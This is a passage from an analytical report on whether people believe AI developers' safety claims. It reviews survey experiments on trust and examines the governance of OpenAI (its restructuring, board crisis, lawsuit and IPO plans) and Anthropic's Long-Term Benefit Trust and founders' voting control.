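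In a second stage, participants chose between two companies, each good on one trait and middling on the rest. The table gives the bad and good versions of each trait, how many points the good version added to the rating, and how often people chose the company with the good version over one that was good on another trait.

| Trait | Bad version | Good version | Points added | Chosen in pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
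| Transparency | Gives no explanation of how its AI works | Gives full explanations | 1.82 | 72% |
| Benevolence | Neither envisions benefits for society nor uses customers' feedback | Does both | 1.52 | 65% |
| Standards | Follows its own internal standards | Follows international industry standards | 0.62 | 58% |
| Reliability | AI works in standard environments | AI also works in a variety of complex ones | 0.14 | 38% |
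| Data | Trains on a little public data | Trains on a little data designed for the task | 0.02 | 17% |

A company with the bad version of every trait scored about 2.9, so full explanations alone raised its rating by more than 50%. Even selective explanations added 0.87. National standards added 0.47, nearly as much as international ones, which suggests that people mainly wanted someone outside the company to set the rules.

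Prissé and colleagues offer two reasons why performance counted for so little. People may assume that the AI will be good enough for their modest needs. They may also expect not to follow the technical details, and so look for signs that society is monitoring the company. The second reason would explain why explanations helped even though nothing in the descriptions suggested that participants would understand them, since a company that explains itself in public gives experts a chance to object.

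The two most valued traits also reinforced each other. Good intentions added about 0.4 points more when the company also gave full explanations. Prissé and colleagues take this to mean that people trust what a company says when its actions support it.

The wording of the descriptions exaggerates the contrast with performance. The least transparent companies gave no explanation at all, while the least reliable still sold a product that worked normally in ordinary conditions. No company in the experiment sold AI that failed often or hurt anyone. Reliability would probably have mattered much more if some products had been dangerous, which is the kind of risk that safety claims address.

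The experiment also left out owners, investors and founders. Ownership could still matter through the traits that people valued, since owners decide how much a company discloses and whether it listens to the public. Participants were told as fact that a company gave full explanations, so they did not need to judge this from who owned it. The public hears such claims from the company itself and has to decide whether to believe them, and knowing who owns the company might help.

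### Home country as an ownership cue

People who know nothing about a developer's board often know which country the developer comes from. That is a crude clue to who controls the company, because it indicates which government can give it orders.

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025. All had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products, and they rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT on five-point scales. For trust in the model's competence, DeepSeek averaged 3.58 and ChatGPT 3.50. The gap was wider for emotional trust, which included willingness to share feelings with the model, with DeepSeek at 3.44 and ChatGPT at 3.18.

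Most of DeepSeek's advantage came from people who trusted the Chinese government's handling of AI. Among those with high trust in the government, DeepSeek led by 0.19 points on competence and 0.43 on emotional trust. Among those with low trust, it trailed by 0.02 on competence and led by only 0.09 on emotional trust. The two products differ in many ways besides nationality, including how well they suit Chinese users and how easily people in China can access them. Those differences could explain DeepSeek's average lead, but they don't easily explain why the lead depended on how much people trusted the government.

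Huang and colleagues did not experimentally vary respondents' views of the government, so something else, such as patriotism, may explain both those views and respondents' trust in the products. The respondents were mostly students, with an average age of 19, and were surveyed only weeks after DeepSeek suddenly became famous worldwide. The researchers measured trust in using the products and asked nothing about either company's safety statements.

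The 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers found a similar pattern. Researchers with first degrees from the United States rated Western companies about 0.7 points above Chinese ones on average. Those with first degrees from China also rated Western companies higher, but by less than 0.3 points. In the RAND survey, Americans who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government, and also more likely to choose private firms. Concern about a foreign rival can apparently raise trust in an American company even when the company itself hasn't changed.

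### A public provider and a public shareholder

Governments could also own AI directly. The AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists record their experiment designs, lists a US study of how people would respond to a government AI assistant. The plan was for about 5,000 adults to make ten choices each between assistants that varied in provider, performance, usage limits and monthly price. Half would choose between versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and the other half would also see a "Public AI assistant".

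The government assistant appeared at random with one of two labels, either "Provided by U.S. Digital Service" or one describing it as sponsored by that agency and powered by Google and OpenAI. Comparing them should show whether people value a government operator or merely a government's name on a private product. The experiment was due to run from January 12 to April 12, 2026, and the entry contains no results. It would measure which assistant people choose to use, which may not reflect trust, since someone might pick the public assistant because it was cheap.

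*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, July 2026) reports strong support among Americans for Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund. The 69% comes from Verasight's June survey, but only 849 of the 1,690 respondents answered the version of the question that produced it, so the margin of error is closer to four points than the published 2.8.

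Those 849 people read that "a Senator" had proposed a law making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". They could support or oppose it, strongly or somewhat, but could not say they were unsure. Only 21% supported it strongly, and 48% somewhat. On other questions in the survey that let people say they didn't know, at least a third often did, so some of the mild support probably came from people with no settled view. Verasight did not tell respondents what the transfer might cost, whether shareholders would get compensation, or who would vote the fund's shares.

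The fund's name probably helped as well. Schena (2026) describes the survey as asking about a "sovereign wealth fund", meaning a fund that a government runs for long-term savings, but Verasight's question did not use that term. Napolitan News Service (2025) used it in a February 2025 poll that asked 1,000 registered voters about a wealth fund "owned by the federal government". In that poll, 36% were in favour, 37% were against and 27% were not sure, and three-quarters did not claim to know what a sovereign wealth fund was. The poll was not about AI and came just after President Trump had ordered such a fund to be created, so the wording cannot account for the whole difference. But "the American public" is plainly a more attractive owner than "the federal government", even if the same officials would manage the money.

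Support for the transfer is also weak evidence of trust. Stanciuc links this support to layoffs at technology companies that were spending more on AI, and people who fear for their jobs may want a share of the profits whatever they think of the companies' honesty. Owning half the stock would not necessarily bring control, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust shows.

### Choosing an owner and believing a claim

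None of these studies randomly varied what people were told about a developer's owner and then measured how likely they thought the same safety claim was to be true. The surveys by Zhang and Dafoe and by Sargent and colleagues record which organisations people prefer. Prissé and colleagues assigned company traits at random, but ownership was not among them. Huang and colleagues compared two real products, and the registered US experiment varies the provider but records which product people choose.

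Verasight's wealth fund question comes closest in design. The other half of its sample, 841 people, read the same proposal with Sanders's name attached, and 64% supported it, compared with 69% without his name. Among Republicans, support was 48% with his name and 59% without it. Sanders is a politician, not an owner, and supporting a proposal is not the same as believing a claim. But the wording was otherwise identical, so only his name or chance could explain the difference. The overall five-point drop is barely larger than chance alone could produce with samples of that size.

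An experiment on safety claims would need larger groups. Suppose 50% of people believe a developer's claim that its model is safe when they read that the developer is an ordinary company, and 55% believe it when they read that a charity controls the developer. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to decide how much to explain, because reading that a charity appoints the directors will mean little to people who have never thought about how directors are chosen.

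## OpenAI: from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Since 2015, OpenAI has claimed under three legal structures that its mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, outranks profit. A fourth structure, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and dropped about four months later, would have ended nonprofit control. Each change of structure affected which decisions the claim covered and who could act if OpenAI broke it.

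### A charity that came to need investors

OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up in 2015 as a Delaware charity. Its safety claims required very little trust at first, because it had no profit and no shareholders entitled to collect any. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to help. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice describes those people as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

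The founders expected donations to pay for the research. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, explains why they didn't. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. By 2018 the board had concluded that donations could never cover such costs and that OpenAI had to pay engineers competitively to keep them.

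In 2019 the board therefore created a for-profit arm, which it controlled. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the charity. OpenAI set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. It also warned investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that it might never make one.

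That warning went against OpenAI's own interest, since telling investors that they come second makes it harder to raise money from them. The cap was weaker evidence. An investor whose return stops at 100 times the original stake wants much the same things as any other investor until the company becomes enormously successful, so the cap would do little to reduce commercial pressure for years. Outsiders also couldn't work out when the cap would start to matter, because OpenAI had still not published the details of its current caps when it abolished them in 2025, according to Not For Private Gain.

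Microsoft became the main investor, supplying billions of dollars and custom-built supercomputers. In the letter to Bonta, OpenAI insists that Microsoft never controlled it. Microsoft had no seat on the charity's board, and its non-voting observer left in July 2024 after less than a year. These facts concern formal control, not the informal kind that Weiss describes. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so in principle the charity's board could have refused to sell the most valuable product the company might ever make.

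### The board removes Altman

In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as directors. In its announcement, the board accused Altman of not being consistently candid with the directors but gave no examples. After nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

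OpenAI's board could dismiss its CEO without investors' consent, but it couldn't keep him out. Not For Private Gain cites a Reuters report from that week that investors were considering suing the board, although OpenAI had warned that the mission came first.

The employees' motives are still in dispute. A group of charities, labour leaders and foundations that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 argued that the staff were protecting the value of their shares. OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was "zero support" for this and no reason to doubt the employees' integrity. An outsider can't settle the question, because employees would have made the same threat whether they admired Altman or feared for their shares. But OpenAI created the for-profit arm partly to offer staff a financial interest in the company, and that interest gave them a reason to oppose any decision that would lower its value,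 including a decision to halt a lucrative model.

The crisis was a poor test of OpenAI's safety claims. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that a law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal. The episode is evidence that the charity's board could not remove a popular chief executive, but only indirect evidence about whether it could stop a dangerous release.

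OpenAI added five independent directors in the following months. It also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, set up a whistleblower hotline and created a committee on mission and strategy. OpenAI says the charity emerged "stronger than ever". Its procedures may be stronger, but the new directors also knew that most of the directors who fired Sam Altman had lost their seats.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

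On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The charity would hire its own staff and pursue projects in health care, education and science. It would have held a minority stake in the company, which press reports valued at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain puts that stake at between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the estimate of OpenAI's value. Because the attorneys general supervise charities, they would have lost nearly all their power over the business, and only shareholders could have sued if it neglected its mission.

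OpenAI restructured to raise money. It said that many potential investors had turned it down because of its structure, and that those who did invest made their money conditional on a quick change. OpenAI had an interest in saying this, because investors' reluctance was its argument for restructuring. If the account is right, people who understood the structure and had money at stake thought it could cost them money. But they may not have been worried about the mission. The lawyers say the structure did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand" shares, and an investor could dislike complicated shares or capped returns without expecting the board ever to put safety first.

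Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024. In February 2025, Musk offered to buy the charity's assets for $97.4 billion, which OpenAI's lawyers later called a sham. Former employees filed a court brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, and the petitioners wrote to Bonta on April 9.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI says its board made the decision itself after consulting the two officials' offices and civic leaders. These accounts can both be true, but OpenAI deserves less credit for the decision if it was made under legal pressure, and both officials were reviewing its plans at the time and had the power to take it to court.

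Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta their letter. They quoted the petitioners' statement that OpenAI proposed "to eliminate any and all control" by the charity over its core work, and said that it was "just not true". By then it wasn't, but when the petitioners wrote it, OpenAI's announced plan was still the December one, in which the charity's role had no connection to building AI. The lawyers treated the statement as a misconception, although OpenAI had changed its plan after the petitioners wrote it.

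### What the attorneys general obtained

The two attorneys general agreed in late October 2025 not to object to a revised restructuring. Bonta's terms are in a signed contract with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Jennings issued a parallel statement for Delaware. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions. The table adapts its comparison of the outcome with the old structure and the abandoned plan.

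| | Old structure, 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the mission outranks profit | Always | No guarantee | On safety and security decisions |
| The charity's power over the business | Direct control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general's oversight of the business | Through the charity's control | Almost none | Through the charity's powers and the signed terms |
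| Who would govern AGI | The charity | Not mentioned | No special role for the charity |
| The charity's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. OpenAI valued this stake at $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In exchange, it gave up its claim on profits above the caps. Outsiders can't tell whether this was a fair trade, because OpenAI has published neither the caps nor the number of shares under the warrant.

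The Foundation owns only 26% of the company but controls it through a separate class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint directors. The Foundation must also approve any change to the mission, any sale of the company and any new shares that would carry a vote on directors. It keeps these rights as long as it holds the Class N stock, which only its own board can decide to give up. Other shareholders can remove some directors by a two-thirds vote.

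In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers said the planned company's directors would have the usual balancing duty of a PBC. Under the October terms, when directors decide safety and security issues, they must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and the company must give it an effective right to approve safety decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its safety information. The committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even when the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds.

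The committee already had that authority. The attorneys general made sure OpenAI could not move the committee into the company, or materially change its powers without telling California first. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board document that defines those powers. Not For Private Gain also doubts that part-time directors can supervise a company of thousands without their own full-time staff.

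Under the California Attorney General's terms, the company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, which Delaware law would not have required. Its senior managers must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or of mission, and must pay for any experts the state hires to examine the proposal. A San Francisco court settles disputes. A less impressive term requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in keeping their loyalties separate, which the company's own chief compliance officer will help to provide.

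The California agreement ends with a clause saying that the attorney general is "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI told his office. On those facts, the state was in something like the position of a member of the public reading a system card, even though it had lawyers and subpoena power. But the agreement depends on OpenAI having left out nothing material, and the state reserved all its rights, so OpenAI risks a court case if it misled the state. Most of the safety claims OpenAI makes to the public have no comparable backing.

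### The critics and OpenAI's defence

Not For Private Gain's assessment calls the outcome far better than the December plan but worse than what OpenAI had before. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, wrote it with others, including lawyers from two advocacy groups. Under the old structure the mission came first in everything, but it now comes first only on safety and security. The assessment expresses regret that the rule does not explicitly extend to other conflicts between mission and profit, such as lobbying.

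They also worry about the overlap between the two boards. In November 2025, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter was also on the company's. The attorneys general required a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. In 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors were on both boards, leaving two who served only on the Foundation's, the minimum required.

The terms also give the Foundation a conflict of interest, since it can stop a release and owns a large part of the shares. At the October 2025 valuation, a halt that cut the share price by 5% would cost it $6.5 billion in charitable funds. Not For Private Gain makes a similar point about the warrant, which pays out only if the company grows very fast and might therefore bias the safety committee towards speed.

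In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, Altman said that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The Foundation no longer has any right to govern AGI beyond its general powers over directors and safety. Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI either, and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Altman may well have been sincere in 2023, but his commitment depended on a structure that OpenAI's board could change, and the board changed it in under three years.

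Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen goes further. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. But in November 2023 the charity's board did try to impose a decision, and failed. This supports Weissman's pessimism about the future but doesn't quite fit his account of the past.

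In its letter to Bonta, OpenAI mainly argues that the realistic alternative is worse. Rivals with no charitable purpose are spending tens of billions of dollars, and if OpenAI cannot match them, AGI will belong to companies with no obligation to the public. A charity with a minority stake in the leading developer might do more good than one with full control of an insignificant developer. This is a serious argument, but it sets no limit on concessions to investors. It justified the for-profit arm in 2019 and the removal of the caps in 2025, and it could justify the next concession just as well. A company that cared only about money would make the same argument, so outsiders can learn very little from it about OpenAI's motives.

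OpenAI's lawyers had a stronger reply to the petitioners' legal case. The petitioners said that OpenAI had failed to protect charitable assets and had violated its tax-exempt status, and they wanted the state to value those assets and give them to independent charities. OpenAI answered that the charity's assets were mainly its financial interests in the for-profit arm, which it had received in 2019 in exchange for independently valued assets and had never given away. The Mozilla Foundation has a similar structure, as it owns the company behind the Firefox browser. Bonta and Jennings did not order the transfer the petitioners wanted.

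The letter also attacks the critics' motives, saying that OpenAI's most powerful detractors, Musk above all, "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters". That is a fair point about Musk, who owns a competitor, but a much weaker one about charities and labour leaders. OpenAI's own conflict of interest in defending its restructuring is at least as large. The letter also describes xAI as a PBC, a year after xAI had given up that status. If lawyers arguing about corporate structure could miss this change, ordinary readers have little chance of noticing it.

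### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and sued in August 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning the charity into a business, and accused Microsoft of helping them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. He had also asked the court early on to block the restructuring, arguing that the attorneys general might never approve it. The court refused, according to a filing OpenAI (2026) made shortly before the trial, and the attorneys general later chose not to object.

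On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously for OpenAI because Elon Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, and *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, more than three years before he filed. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (*Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, OPB, 2026). The court dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026).

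The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, it also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped or whether Musk had forfeited his claim by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff for a competing business. The verdict is no reason to trust OpenAI more or less, even though a headline saying that a jury found it "not liable" sounds like a finding about its honesty.

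Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, though the judge suggested he would struggle. As of early December 2026, there were no reliable reports of a ruling on an appeal.

The trial may have damaged public trust more than the verdict restored it. After the second week, the journalist Max Chafkin called the case a public test of the AI industry's credibility, in which both sides seemed to be giving up the "moral high ground" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised*, 2026). His assessment is one observer's impression, not a measurement of public opinion.

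### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork with the US securities regulator in June 2026 for a stock market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). OpenAI now plans to go public in 2027.

In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman promised that nonprofit control "will not change". The lawyers' letter to Bonta that month called the charitable mission OpenAI's "North Star". On December 3, 2026, Brockman, now the company's president, used the same phrase in a memo telling staff that the north star would be "time-discounted revenue", which means revenue that counts for less the later it arrives. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, summarises Bloomberg's report on the memo. Brockman wrote that staff should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it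 and plan six months ahead instead of two years. He made exceptions for long-term bets such as drug development and said the company would keep investing in its most advanced reasoning models.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. An organisation can pursue revenue without abandoning its mission, and the duty on safety decisions binds OpenAI's directors regardless of any memo to staff. But staff decide every day which problems to work on, long before a question reaches the safety committee, and safety research seldom produces revenue within six months.

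OpenAI is under financial pressure but isn't about to run out of money. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and around 20% below the company's own expectations. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. According to Forlini's source, it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at that rate.

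Selling shares to the public would not remove the Foundation's Class N stock, but it could make it easier for other shareholders to dismiss directors the Foundation supports. Dismissing a director takes two-thirds of the votes. If every share has one vote and the Foundation holds 26%, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining votes to reach that threshold. If new share sales reduced the Foundation to 15%, they would need about 78%. Even then, they could not remove more than a third of the board in a year. A listing would help outsiders by requiring OpenAI to publish audited accounts and describe its legal risks to investors, who can sue if the description is false.

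### Whether the changes affected belief

Polls provide almost no evidence of whether changes in OpenAI's structure raised or lowered belief in its safety claims, and none of the surveys discussed here asked about those claims. Morning Consult's brand tracking from April 2025 to April 2026 covers both the May reversal and the October restructuring. Over that period, OpenAI's net trust fell by less than a point more than the average for AI brands, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 2018 and 2019 surveys, conducted before and after the move to capped profits, are not comparable with each other.

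There is better evidence about people who knew the structure well. The former employees who supported Musk's lawsuit told the court that control by a charity had been "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". They called it a safeguard that kept the company from straying. They understood the structure when they joined, and some of them believed the company's promises partly because of it. But they were a small, self-selected group. When the charity's board used its control to fire the chief executive in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff took his side.

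## Anthropic: an independent trust, large investors and a stock market listing

All seven of Anthropic's founders used to work at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of OpenAI's Charter, according to a 2024 article in Time. They left in 2021 and decided against putting a charity in charge of their new company. Anthropic is instead a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who own no shares, can appoint a majority of the board. Anthropic presents the trust as a reason to believe that the company will not sacrifice safety to profit. This is hard to reconcile with its need to convince investors that the trust will not ruin them, because evidence that reassures either audience tends to worry the other.

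### How the trustees control the board

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic argued that customers and suppliers can refuse terms they dislike, while the general public bears the risks of AI without having agreed to any terms. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows directors to consider the public, but Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told Time that it gives them "a flexibility, not a mandate". Anthropic created the trust to give directors a reason to use that flexibility, since the trustees can replace them.

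The trustees' power comes from Class T, a special class of stock that Anthropic created at the close of a funding round in 2023. It entitled them to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board now has seven seats, and the trustees fill four of them.

The trustees have been slow to use their power to elect directors. They elected their first, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent, in May 2024, although Vox had reported that they would do so in autumn 2023. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) points out that the trustees had elected only three of the six sitting directors, and that the chief executive could break ties under the charter then in force. As chief executive, Amodei would have won any vote that split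 the trust's directors from the other three.

The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they can also ask for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, though Anthropic may refuse to protect customers' confidential information or when the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. The three lawyers designed the trust for Anthropic, so they know its terms well but are hardly neutral about its merits.

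The trustees' rights to notice and information do not include a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing to sell shares, says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who want to stop a model's release have to persuade the directors or replace them. The directors they elect owe shareholders the same legal duties as the other directors, and Time inferred from this that they face similar incentives.

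### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. By October 2026 the only original trustee left was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Lichtenberg lists the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

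In the filing, Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the original five, resigned before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke probably reassures far more people than Christiano did, although Christiano was better qualified to notice a badly designed safety test.

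Anthropic says that the trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time and service. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, put that payment at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

A trustee can still gain from good relations with the company. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who planned to return to Stanford University that summer, had been appointed to the trust. In August he left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he was lenient as a trustee. But a trustee who might want an executive job or another paid term has a conflict of interest that a ban on owning shares does not remove.

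### The clause that lets shareholders end the trust

Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to come by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the shareholders. It also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The majority required grows as the trust gains power. Anthropic explained that the trust was an experiment and that people seldom get something like this right the first time. It added, "We're not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate."

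The clause has one defence from outside the company. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports on a paper by Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there. They study "mission guardians", people who can override a company's investors for the sake of its mission, and know of only three companies that have had them: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

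When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts followed, seven US states sold almost $1 billion of investments, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories Israel controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.

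Fried sees the same pattern in OpenAI's board crisis. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats, Altman got his job back, and safety researchers later left. Fried argues that the OpenAI Foundation is no more constrained today than the old board was, because investors cannot get rid of it. He doubts the current directors will do anything drastic, but thinks a structure has to work for decades and with less agreeable people.

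A supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed, a power Gioino calls a "kill switch". Fried expects the trustees to use their power moderately because they don't want to lose it. They can push the company in a certain direction, he said, but "they can't go too far". He prefers this arrangement to OpenAI's, though he concedes that it is untested and could slow the company down.

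The argument is convincing about small disagreements. Trustees whom investors tolerate may influence appointments, testing budgets and release dates for years, while a board that attempts one dramatic act may lose all its influence. But the most important safety commitments concern dramatic acts, such as withholding a very profitable model for a year. If Fried is right that the trustees will give way when investors strongly object, the trust adds very little to the credibility of such a promise. His evidence also comes from only two failures, and the OpenAI board failed mainly because the staff rebelled. A clause letting investors end the trust would not have prevented that.

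*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier treated the same clause as the structure's main weakness. Anthropic had not published the size of the majority required, and a few investors might hold enough shares to reach it. They might never need to vote, since the threat alone could make the trustees comply. The paper also took the secrecy as evidence that the percentage was embarrassing, because publishing it would otherwise do Anthropic almost no harm.

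One commenter replied that "powerless" was too strong, because law and politics limit the powers of many institutions. The commenter put the chance that a simple majority of investors could override the trust at under 5%. Another suggested that the details might be embarrassing because the trust was strong, which could frighten investors who had just watched OpenAI nearly collapse.

Anthropic's replies were partial. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an employee, told the author that he expected the company to publish more. Israel told Time that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they would not count towards a supermajority. The author then got the company's charter from Delaware and found the voting thresholds in it. However, AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* concluded that most of the shareholders' power over the trust probably lay in the trust agreement, which remained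 secret. On October 7, 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish that agreement.

The commenter had reason to suspect a reassurance problem. After OpenAI's crisis, investors and customers asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them that it could not. Anthropic was telling investors that the trust could not do what OpenAI's board had done, while telling the public that the trust was a check on the company. Both statements can be true if the trust has moderate powers, but each audience heard the part that suited it, and only the trust agreement would show how the two parts fit together.

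### The founders' controlling share

The stock market listing in November 2026 changed the balance again. Anthropic set out five classes of stock in its filing of October 26.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On certain limited matters | None |
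| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |

The founders' single share elects the other three directors. It disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, adds that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

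Gioino's headline about a mission that Wall Street can veto predates the founders' majority share of the votes. If the founders' votes count towards the supermajority needed to end the trust, the other shareholders, with at most 49.9%, could not reach it without them. If the threshold is 85%, as reported, the founders would need about 70% of the remaining votes to end the trust. The founders would therefore hold most of the power that Fried praised as a check by investors.

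The founders have an easier route than ending the trust. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the trust's four seats belongs to a "designated" director. If the trustees fill that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject their decision and put it to a vote of employees. Nasdaq-listed companies normally need an independent nominating committee, but KSL reports that Anthropic is using an exemption to include its president, Daniela Amodei. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister.

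The trustees therefore have three secure seats, the founders have three, and the employees can decide who gets the seventh. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees might well side with the trustees, since many joined because of the company's safety claims. But almost all of OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive in 2023, when they too had a financial interest that a safety decision could damage.

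Anthropic says the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Lichtenberg reports that each also owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A pause that cut the share price by 10% would cost each founder about $2 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of the stake, which would reduce the personal loss to about $400 million if they keep the pledge. The pledge reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, and outsiders can't enforce the pledge.

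### The investors

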